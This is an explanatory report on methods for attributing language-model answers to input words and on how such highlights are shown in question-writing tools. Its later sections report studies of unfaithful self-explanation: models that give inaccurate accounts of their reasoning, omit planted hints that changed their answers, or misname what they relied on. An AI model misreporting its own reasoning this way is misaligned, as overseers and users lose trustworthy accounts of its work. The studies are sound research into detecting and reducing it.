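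The method also gives credit to redundant clues. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum *a* + *b* reaches its ceiling halfway, so each clue has an average slope of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Shapley values are the same here, but the two methods can give different scores. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because raising the other input never changes the result. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

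The choice of baseline determines what the scores explain. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use vectors of zeros. No real question has this form, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is a natural limit of unimportance. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to models that answer questions about images, tables and passages. Its baseline kept the image, table or passage but replaced the question with padding, the filler for unused positions, so the scores cover only what the question's words added.

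Suppose a model gives *Madama Butterfly* a probability of 0.90 with the question and 0.15 from the passage alone. The scores for the question's words then add up to 0.75. If the passage alone already gives 0.88, the scores add up to only 0.02, and the highlights reveal almost nothing about why the model chose this answer. Mudrakarta and colleagues left out cases where the empty question produced the same answer. Such cases were common, as their image model kept about 44% of its original accuracy with no question.

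In one example that Mudrakarta and colleagues kept, the image model correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. Changing "symmetrical" to "spherical" did not change the answer, as expected from the word's low score. Mudrakarta and colleagues then used such scores to write questions that the models got wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues had found a similar oddity in a model that predicts the type of answer a question requires. In that model, the name "charles" counted towards predicting a "yes or no" answer.

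### The dispute over attention

An attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors at different positions. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they look like importance scores, and researchers have often displayed them as highlights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether this use is justified. Its main model passed a text through a recurrent network and then applied a single attention layer.

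One study first compared the ranking of words by attention with the rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On questions about CNN news articles, where the model has to supply a missing name, attention's average τ was 0.20 with gradients and 0.16 with leave-one-out. On three sets of simple made-up stories called bAbI, the averages ran from 0.11 to 0.31. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better.

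The recurrent layer probably explains the mismatch. The vector that attention weights at the position of "Nagasaki" also holds information from the surrounding words, so a large weight on a position is not a large weight on the word there. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent layer with one that treats each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to 0.48 on CNN and to between 0.66 and 0.84 on bAbI. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that a word can affect a recurrent network's output through routes that bypass attention.

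Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same output, and found them. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitutes "was", yet the model's score for the review was 0.01 both times. They argue that the two words can't both be the one responsible for that score.

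Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but not the argument from substitute weights. The component that computes the weights learned to do so together with the rest of the network, so inserting other weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would behave that way. A second set of weights also doesn't make the first one wrong, because a yes-or-no classifier reduces about 179 words of a film review to one number, and many different weightings will produce the same number. On this view, attention offers an explanation, though perhaps not the only one.

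They also tested the model with equal attention weights for all words. On two news datasets it did almost as well as before, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.960 on one of them, compared with 0.964 originally. The weights mattered little on those datasets, so tampering with them there can't show whether attention explains the model's answers. They then retrained the model from eight random starting points and found that on some texts the weights varied a lot without any tampering.

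In their most informative test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the trained attention weights to a simpler model that handles each word in isolation. It scored 0.905 on film reviews, compared with 0.863 when all words had equal weight. They also managed to train other networks to make the original predictions with different attention weights, though these differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's substitutes did. With the new weights, the simple model scored only 0.700 on film reviews and did worse on two of the other three datasets. The original weights evidently held information about the words.

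Both papers can be right, because they use different standards. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that attention weights aren't arbitrary, but not that deleting a high-weight word will change the answer, which is what a question writer needs to know. Its experiments also covered only two-way classification. However, they point out that shuffling the weights disturbed the CNN question-answering model much more than the classifiers, so the case against attention is weaker for question answering than the title "Attention is not Explanation" suggests.

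### Learning which attention heads to use

A modern language model has many attention mechanisms, called heads, in every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 in total. Averaging their weights treats them all as equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, scores a piece of text *s* as

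score(s) = Σ θₕ × Aₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all the heads, Aₕ(s) is the total weight that head *h* puts on the tokens of *s*, averaged over the answer's tokens, and θₕ is the head's learned coefficient.

Suppose two heads have coefficients of 2.0 and 0.1. One sentence receives weights of 0.6 and 0.1 from them, and another receives 0.1 and 0.7. Plain averaging ranks the second sentence higher, at 0.40 against 0.35. AT2 gives the first sentence 1.21 and the second 0.27.

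The coefficients come from removal experiments:

1. Take 2,000 training examples, each with a text, a question and the model's answer.
2. For each example, make 32 shortened versions by dropping every token of the text with a probability of one half.
3. Measure the probability of the original answer under each version and convert it to a logit.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the tokens that remain track those logits as closely as possible.

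Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer requires no removals and took less than half the time of one forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every answer, so after roughly 2,000 answers AT2 has needed fewer runs in total.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate the method by giving Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asking how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. The model answered 21 yards and added that Rackers had made three, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in the nineteenth layer put high weights on those three numbers in the report, while two others emphasised unrelated passages. Averaging over all heads gave the top score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2's highlights closely resembled those from 256 removals.

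AT2's coefficients worked about as well when learned from a general set of instructions as when learned on the task in question. So an attention head's usefulness seems fairly stable across kinds of text, which the method has to assume. AT2 also assumes that the effects of removing different pieces of text add up, and redundant passages break that assumption, as they do for ContextCite.

### Combining attention with gradients

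An attention weight says how much of a position's vector a head passes on, but nothing about what that vector does to the answer. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan (2026) introduce in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, fills the gap with a gradient. In each layer, attention multiplies a "value vector" for every token by that token's weight and adds up the results. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient of the next token's logit (here its raw score before softmax) with respect to this sum. The score of input token *i* in that layer is

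Hᵢ = ReLU(λᵢ × **w** · **v**ᵢ)

where λᵢ is the attention weight, **v**ᵢ is the value vector and **w** is the gradient. Suppose **w** is (0.3, −0.1). A token with a value vector of (2, 1) and a weight of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Another token has a higher weight, 0.8, but its value vector is (−1, 2), so the product is 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4 and ReLU turns it into 0. The model paid more attention to the second token, but what it passed on counted against the answer. Because ReLU discards negative scores, Grad-ELLM can't show which words opposed the answer, only which ones supported it.

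Grad-ELLM adds the scores over several layers. The best number of layers varied with the model and dataset, so Huang and Chan chose it from five options each time. Softmax tends to concentrate nearly all the attention weight on a few tokens, so they instead rescale the underlying similarities to run from 0 to 1, which gives a dense highlight. In a long negative film review, Grad-ELLM highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to mark "positive" or words near it. Huang and Chan say the drawback of a dense highlight is that a little noise can reorder the top words.

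### Sending the answer backwards

A language model computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of its final vector with a stored output vector for that token. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the answer token's output vector and carries it backward through the layers, changing it at each one into the vector that would play the same role there. Each word's score is the dot product of its vector with the "effective target" that results at the bottom.

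A small example shows why this works. Suppose a word's vector is the single number 0.7, and one layer adds three times its input to that input, giving 0.7 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.8. If the answer's output vector is 0.5, the logit is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. Working backwards, the layer turns the output vector into 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2, and multiplying that by the word's vector gives the same logit, 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The backward calculation needs only one pass for all the words.

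In a linear network like this one, the effective target is the ordinary gradient. Real networks also contain attention weights and gates, which control how much of a signal passes through. LTP first freezes these weights and gates at their values for the current input, which makes the content that flows through them easy to trace. It then separately estimates how the words influenced the weights and gates. In the football question, for instance, the word "shortest" may direct attention to the digits in "21" without supplying any of them. By default, LTP splits the credit equally between content and control.

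For the gates, Jantsch and colleagues replace the local slope with the ratio of output to input. On the levelled-off function from earlier, the slope at *x* = 2 is 0, but the ratio is 1/2, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct score of 1. They also explain logits rather than probabilities, because the gradients of the probabilities vanish when the model is nearly certain. As a result, LTP misses words that make an answer more likely only by lowering rival answers' scores.

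Unlike integrated gradients, LTP's scores don't add up to the quantity they explain. Its treatment of attention loses about 2.3% of the total in each layer, and across Llama-3.1-8B the normalised gap between the scores' sum and the logit averaged 0.73, compared with 1.01 for the plain gradient score. The scores are therefore better for ranking words than for stating what share of the answer each one accounts for. LTP must also keep the intermediate results of the whole forward pass in memory, which becomes difficult with very long texts.

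### Pairing answer words with passages

The methods so far score the input for a given answer. When the answer is long and there are several retrieved passages, a reader may also want to know which passage led the model to produce which words. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes MIRAGE, a method that matches passages to words in the answer in two steps.

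It first finds the answer tokens that depended on the passages. At each position in the answer, it computes the model's probabilities for the next token with the passages and without them, and measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

m = Σ P(t) × log[P(t) / Q(t)]

The sum is over all possible tokens *t*, where P is the probability of *t* with the passages and Q is its probability without them. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the passages raise the probability of "9" from 0.2 to 0.9. Then *m* is about 1.15. For a word like "the", whose probability might rise from 0.94 to 0.95, *m* is about 0.001. In the version that needs no tuning, MIRAGE marks tokens whose *m* is more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.

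For each marked token, MIRAGE then finds the token that the model would have favoured without the passages. It takes the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities and scores each passage token by the length of its gradient. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that made the model write "9" instead of its guess from memory. MIRAGE keeps the top three passage tokens, or the top 5%, and cites the passages that contain them.

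Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on a question about how a library book's bar code sets off the security alarm. In one answer, the model Zephyr 7B wrote that staff "desensitize" a book at checkout, and MIRAGE traced this to a passage that used the same word. In another answer, the model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. One passage mentioned a keypad code, but for stopping an alarm that had already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing for this claim, while a separate program that checks whether passages support claims accepted the keypad passage.

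Qi and colleagues also compared MIRAGE with human judgments on short answers in five languages. Without tuning, MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, about as often as the checking program (84%), which has 11 billion parameters and needed a translation service. But the annotators judged whether a passage supported the answer, not whether the model had used it, so high agreement is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. MIRAGE can also cite several passages when they repeat the same information.

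### Cost, access and assumptions

| Method | Work for one answer | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per word or sentence | Answer probabilities | The shortened text is still a fair test |
| Gradient score | One forward and one backward pass | Gradients | The output changes in a straight line as a word's vector shrinks to zero |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 of each pass | Gradients | The baseline represents a missing question |
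| Average attention | Almost nothing extra | Attention weights | Every head is equally informative |
| AT2 | Under half a forward pass, after about 64,000 training runs | Attention weights | Each head is equally useful on every text, and effects add up |
| Grad-ELLM | One forward and one backward pass per answer token | Gradients and attention internals | The chosen layers carry the relevant effects |
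| LTP | One forward and one backward pass per answer token | All weights and intermediate results | A fixed split of credit between content and control |
| MIRAGE | Runs with and without the passages, plus one backward pass per marked token | Gradients | The model's guess from memory is the right comparison |

Huang and Chan timed several methods on a film review with Llama-3.1-8B. Raw attention took 0.31 seconds, Grad-ELLM 0.32 and the gradient score 0.63. Integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds with only 16 points, and a method that blanks out one token at a time took 45 seconds.

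Every method in the table except leave-one-out needs access to the model's internals, which rules out commercial models that people can reach only through a company's servers. With an open model, gradient scores are fast enough to recompute at every keystroke. A question writer can then delete the two or three most strongly highlighted phrases, separately and together, to check whether the answer depends on them.

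## Answers reached in several steps, and models that name their own clues

The methods described so far connect input words directly to an answer, but models often answer in stages. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". Leave-one-out would probably give "Dallas" and "capital" high scores whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised that "Austin" follows sentences like this one. A highlight can't show the intermediate step, "Texas", because that word isn't in the input.

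A different problem arises when a model writes down its steps. One test question asks how many letters come between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The director is Martha Coolidge, so the answer is 4 ("arth"). Suppose the model writes down her name before counting. If we then delete the name from the supplied passage but keep the model's own text, the probability of "4" may barely change, because the name is still in the reasoning. In that case, the sentence that supplied the name gets a low score.

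### Tracing hidden steps

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced Claude's internal calculations to find out whether it used Texas as an intermediate step. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in several unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, the substitute copies the original model's attention weights and includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

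The result is an attribution graph, in which each point is an active feature and each connection shows how strongly one feature affects another. Lindsey and colleagues removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital, which together promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas, so the model uses both the two-step route and a shortcut.

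Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing the activity of these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals.

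In the most informative test, they replaced Dallas with Oakland in the sentence and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have done this, but the test doesn't show how much that link normally contributes to the answer.

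*ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of such graphs, gives similar results for an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the group of features labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the model's top answer, with a probability of 93.4%. The model seems to have stopped at the intermediate step. Altering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 52.7% and gave "Oklahoma" 22.1%. The full graph also contained many groups about other states, which hardly affected the answer. Altering "western state capitals", for instance, left "Austin" at 96.5%.

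These graphs leave out a lot. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and the simplified versions omit most of the features. Because the substitute copies the attention weights, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". This gap is serious for questions where the main difficulty is finding the relevant words, such as picking the right option from a list. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of tens of words. Tracing is therefore a research tool, too slow for a question writer to use while typing.

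### Following influence through written reasoning

Written steps are easier to follow, because they are ordinary text and the existing methods can score them. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a method called CAGE. Its graphs connect pieces of text instead of internal features:

1. For each sentence the model wrote, score everything that came before it, including the model's own earlier sentences. Any existing scoring method will do.
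2. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide the rest by their total so that they add up to 1.
3. Treat each score as the strength of a connection from the earlier sentence to the later one.
4. Follow every path from the answer back to the prompt, multiplying the strengths along each path and adding up the paths that reach the same prompt sentence.

Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 boxes, that each box holds 4 pens, and that she gives away 2 pens. Asked how many are left, the model writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 − 2 = 10", then "The answer is 10". To keep the example small, leave out the sentence that asks the question. If the first step has raw scores of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2 for the three prompt sentences, they become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With made-up scores for the other steps, the graph might look like this:

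| Sentence the model wrote | 3 boxes | 4 pens in each | 2 given away | "3 × 4 = 12" | "12 − 2 = 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | | |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| "The answer is 10" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Scoring the last sentence directly against the prompt would highlight only the 2 pens given away. CAGE also finds the path from the boxes through both calculations, which gives the boxes a score of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. The sentence about 4 pens in each box gets the same score. The sentence about giving pens away gets 0.1 directly and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 through the subtraction, for a total of 0.46. The three scores add up to 1.

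For longer texts, a program calculates all the paths at once with

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

Here A is the table of direct strengths, extended with rows of zeros for the prompt sentences to make it square, and I is the identity matrix. A² contains the paths with two connections, A³ those with three, and so on. The series ends because later sentences can't influence earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scoring on the 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3 and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen 3. They used five underlying scoring methods, including sentence removal and integrated gradients. One dataset consisted of arithmetic problems like Ann's, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the total score was within 50% of an even share. Ann's problem has three relevant sentences, so an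 even share is a third, and any share from one sixth to one half counts. CAGE covers all three sentences, while direct scoring covers none because it gives the whole total to one of them.

CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With sentence removal on Qwen 3 4B, coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44. With integrated gradients, coverage fell slightly on both 8B models. But coverage is higher when the scores match a correct solution, whether or not the model used that solution, so it is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

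Deletion tests are better evidence. They remove the highest-scoring prompt sentences and measure how far the output's probability falls. CAGE did better than direct scoring in every such comparison, by an average of 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. One of those has questions that combine several facts, and in the other the model had to list three of nine given facts. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.232 against 0.235 on a measure where lower is better.

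In the fact-listing task, CAGE also detected an effect that direct scoring did not. In one example, a model listed the second, third and fifth facts in the prompt, and the researchers examined what had led to the last two items on its list. Direct scoring highlighted the third and fifth facts. CAGE also highlighted the second, and Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it had already listed.

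CAGE has to ignore negative influence. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and skipped the division in step 2, values grew out of control and their signs flipped along the paths. CAGE also divides all the credit for a sentence among earlier sentences, even if the sentence states a fact that came from the model's weights, such as "Dallas is in Texas." And it can't reveal steps that the model never wrote down.

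### Whether models mention a planted hint

Asking the model which clues it used would take much less work, and would work even for commercial models that hide their internals. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, object that this is circular, because the explanation comes from the same process it is supposed to help us check. They instead train a separate network on a model's prompts and answers to estimate which sentences mattered.

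An example from Anthropic supports their objection. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, tracing shows one path that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude gives a plausible but unfaithful explanation, describing the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

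Researchers can test such reports on a larger scale by planting hints. They give the model a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, that points to one option. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test on two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

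*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hint types, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that encouraged the model to stay consistent with an earlier answer. The figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgment, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

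Users often see only the final answer and not the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, therefore searched for words related to the hint in each separately, in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
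| Neither | 11.8% |

Models differed greatly. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 19.6% of cases, compared with 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both their reasoning and their answer 58.8% of the time.

A keyword search is a rough test because the list included common words such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear without referring to the hint, and because a response can mention the hint without stating that it affected the answer. Some models might also have picked the same wrong option without the hint. A test limited to cases where a model followed the hint can't detect the opposite error, in which a response credits a hint that the model didn't need.

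### Checking the report against a rerun

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) call a model self-attributive if it names a piece of supplied information when, and only when, its answer depends on that information. They count it as an error if the model leaves out information its answer depends on, or names information its answer doesn't depend on.

To test for dependence, they use a form of leave-one-out that compares whole answers instead of probabilities. Suppose a user asks which Puccini opera is set in Nagasaki and adds, "I think the answer is *Madama Butterfly*, but I'm really not sure." If the model answers *Madama Butterfly*, the researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model gives the same answer at most once, and as non-influential if it gives that answer three or four times. They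 leave out cases where it gives that answer exactly twice. A suggestion that the model doesn't follow also counts as non-influential.

The model must also end its answer with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and lists the information it depended on, or "none". Leaving out an influential suggestion counts as an omission, and listing one that made no difference counts as a false attribution. The overall measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of how often the model lists influential information and how often it leaves out the rest. If 10 suggestions were influential and 100 were not, a model that always writes "none" would be right in 100 of 110 cases, or 91%, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as for random guessing.

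Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading commercial models on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. The table shows five of these models and, in the last row, a small open model.

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named suggestions that made no difference | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
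| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |

Most of the models almost always wrote "none", while GPT-5 mini named the suggestion nearly as often when it made no difference as when it did. But suggestions rarely changed the commercial models' answers. Even on the misconceptions, a wrong suggestion led these models to adopt it at most 11.8% of the time, so the rates for influential suggestions are based on 126 to 396 cases per model.

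How often the model named a clue also depended on how the clue reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro named only 8% of influential user suggestions, but it named an influential answer key 92% of the time when the key was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a user normally doesn't see).

### Training models to report what they used

Zhou and colleagues then used the reruns to train models with a method called CREDIT. They took a model's own answers and changed only the final line. If the suggestion had influenced the answer, they named it there and added, "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise they wrote "none". They then trained the model to reproduce the corrected answers. Besides user suggestions, the training examples included retrieved passages, results from a search tool and answers from another AI.

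Training raised the share of influential suggestions Qwen3-8B named on the 1,708 questions from 6% to 68%, while false attributions rose from 1% to 10%. Its balanced accuracy went from 0.53 to 0.79, higher than that of any commercial model tested. Three other open models improved too, and none became clearly worse at answering the questions.

Comparisons on a smaller set of 105 questions help explain the gain. On this set, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. The untrained model scored 0.51 when told to name only information that changed its answer. The model scored 0.50 when trained on final lines taken from random other examples, so learning the format was not enough. When the researchers instead trained it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer. This fits Young's finding that answers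 often omit hints mentioned in the reasoning.

However, these overall scores make the method look better than it is. A simple rule that names the suggestion whenever it matches the answer scored between 0.76 and 0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. Users can already see whether the two match, so the rule gives them no new information. The harder cases are those where the answer agrees with the suggestion and the model might have given it anyway. In these cases the rule does no better than chance, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.74 on the 1,708 questions. The trained model therefore does give users new information, but it still makes many mistakes.

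The training carried over only partly to kinds of information it hadn't included. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers supplied as a tag attached to the question, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone taught the model to name either the user's suggestion or nothing, so its balanced accuracy in reporting its use of search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Even with the full training, the two Qwen models had trouble when a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information. If the influential one was another AI's answer, they named it only 8% to 9% of the time.

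CREDIT also has the same problem with redundant clues as leave-one-out: if a user's suggestion and a retrieved passage both give the right answer, the "correct" report may be "none". An accurate report also doesn't prove that the model can observe its own workings. The model may have learned to guess, without such observation, which questions it could have answered alone, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it introspects.

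The reports are too coarse for a Quizbowl writer because they identify only whole suggestions or passages. A model can also be told to mark the important words in its own answer, but that report needs checking too. Zhou and colleagues advise that people still rerun the model without each piece of information when the stakes are high.

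## Showing highlights on screen

A scoring method produces a list of numbers, some of which may be negative or belong to fragments of words. To display these scores as highlights, a programmer has to decide how to combine the scores of fragments, which score gets the strongest colour, and what to do with small and negative scores. These decisions can make the same scores look very different on screen.

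### From scores to colours

Suppose a language model answers "Which Puccini opera is set in Nagasaki?" and splits "Puccini" into three tokens, each with a score of 0.04, while "set" is a single token with a score of 0.08. If the program adds up the token scores in each word, "Puccini" gets 0.12 and ranks above "set", but if it averages them, "Puccini" gets 0.04 and ranks below. Adding suits integrated gradients, because the word scores then still sum to the change in the model's output. But when all scores are positive, adding favours words with many tokens. Leave-one-out avoids this problem if it removes all of a word's tokens at once.

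The program then turns each word's score into a colour strength between 0 and 1. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) uses the saturation of red, so that 0 is white, 0.5 is pink and 1 is pure red.

A common way to get numbers in this range is to divide each score by the largest in the text. One word then always has the full colour, even if no word mattered much. A question writer who has reduced the top score from 0.40 to 0.04 will see the same bright red as before. Using the same divisor for every text avoids this. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, divided every score by 0.405, the largest in their whole dataset, so a word with a score of 0.10 had about a quarter of the full colour in any sentence. However, a text with only low scores then looks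 almost blank.

Dividing by the sum of the scores can make the colours too faint to see. In a 100-word text with equal scores, each word would get 1% of the full colour. The web application for *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) had this problem because the scores were spread fairly evenly over many tokens, so it includes an option to scale the scores up.

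A program can set negative scores to zero, ignore their signs, or show them in a second colour. The table shows the same made-up scores in two reasonable displays. Display A sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the largest score. Display B ignores signs and gives full colour to every word with a score of at least 0.10.

| Word | Score | Colour in display A | Colour in display B |
|---|---|---|---|
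| Which | 0.02 | 5% | none |
| Puccini | 0.12 | 30% | full |
| opera | −0.16 | none | full |
| is | 0.00 | none | none |
| set | 0.08 | 20% | none |
| in | 0.02 | 5% | none |
| Nagasaki | 0.40 | full | full |

Display A suggests that the model relied almost entirely on "Nagasaki". Display B suggests that three words mattered equally, although one of them, "opera", made the answer less likely. Neither display contains a calculation error, so readers need to know which rules produced the colours. A second colour for negative scores would remove the worst confusion in display B.

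Leaving weak scores uncoloured is somewhat justified, because they are often less reliable. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes an interface with controls for properties of a generated text. The interface colours stretches of the text with consistently positive or negative scores, to help users anticipate what will change when they move a control. In a test, the coloured tokens changed in the expected direction 81.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for neutral ones.

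Other filters are riskier. *VISTA* (2026), a tool that scores words by removing them, filters out common words before displaying the result. This makes the picture tidier but could hide what a developer needs to see. For example, the image model that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied relied heavily on the word "how", which such a filter might well remove.

### The panels of a writing interface

Wallace and colleagues combined highlights with other information in their tool for trivia writers. The writer typed a question in a box at the upper right of the screen. A "Machine Guesses" panel at the upper left listed the model's top five answers. If the top answer was correct, the tool marked the point in the question where the model first answered correctly. An "Evidence" panel at the lower right showed the question again with its important words highlighted. The highlights came from Elasticsearch's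 highlighter when the writer was writing against the search engine, and from gradient scores when writing against the neural model.

All of this updated as the author typed. An author who added "Un Bel Di" could watch *Madama Butterfly* rise to the top of the guesses and check whether the aria's name was highlighted. Authors tried to make the model answer wrongly or, if they couldn't, to make it answer correctly as late as possible. They had no time limit and could submit a question even if it didn't fool the model.

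The point where the model first answers correctly can shift as a writer adds text. Liu (2024), in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, built a successor to this tool and tested it by typing in ten of his own questions. In most cases, the model buzzed correctly on a clue he had just entered, but buzzed later in the question once he had added more text. For a question on Burkina Faso, it first buzzed just after a clue about President Blaise Compaoré's resignation. Once he had entered the whole question, it buzzed only at the final clue, which names the capital. A writer watching the marker might conclude that the model could no longer answer from the Compaoré clue, although it could when the question stopped there.

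Liu's tool also used colour for several purposes. Influential phrases were green, hard-to-pronounce words were cyan, and countries that rarely appear in questions were purple. An author therefore had to remember that only the green marks related to the model's answer.

### Highlights inside the writing box

In spring 2023, researchers ran a question-writing competition with a new interface, which *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes in detail. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) presents the questions as a dataset called AdvQA. Writers began by choosing a Wikipedia page, whose title was the answer to their question. The interface displayed the page so that they could look for clues.

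Unlike the earlier tool, this one put the highlights inside the writing box, so authors could see them without looking at another panel. In a question about Apple, for instance, it highlighted "company" because replacing that word was most likely to change the model's prediction.

Below the writing box, a panel showed Wikipedia passages that two search systems had retrieved for the question. One system matched words using tf-idf. The other, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), compared vectors representing the meaning of the question and the passages. A small reading model then sorted the results by relevance. If the correct answer appeared at the top, the question's author was supposed to revise the question. The passages also showed authors the text that linked a clue to the answer.

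A panel on the right showed answers from two small language models. DistilBERT picked its answer out of Wikipedia text, while T5 answered from memory. A wrong answer got the tag "Fooled This Machine".

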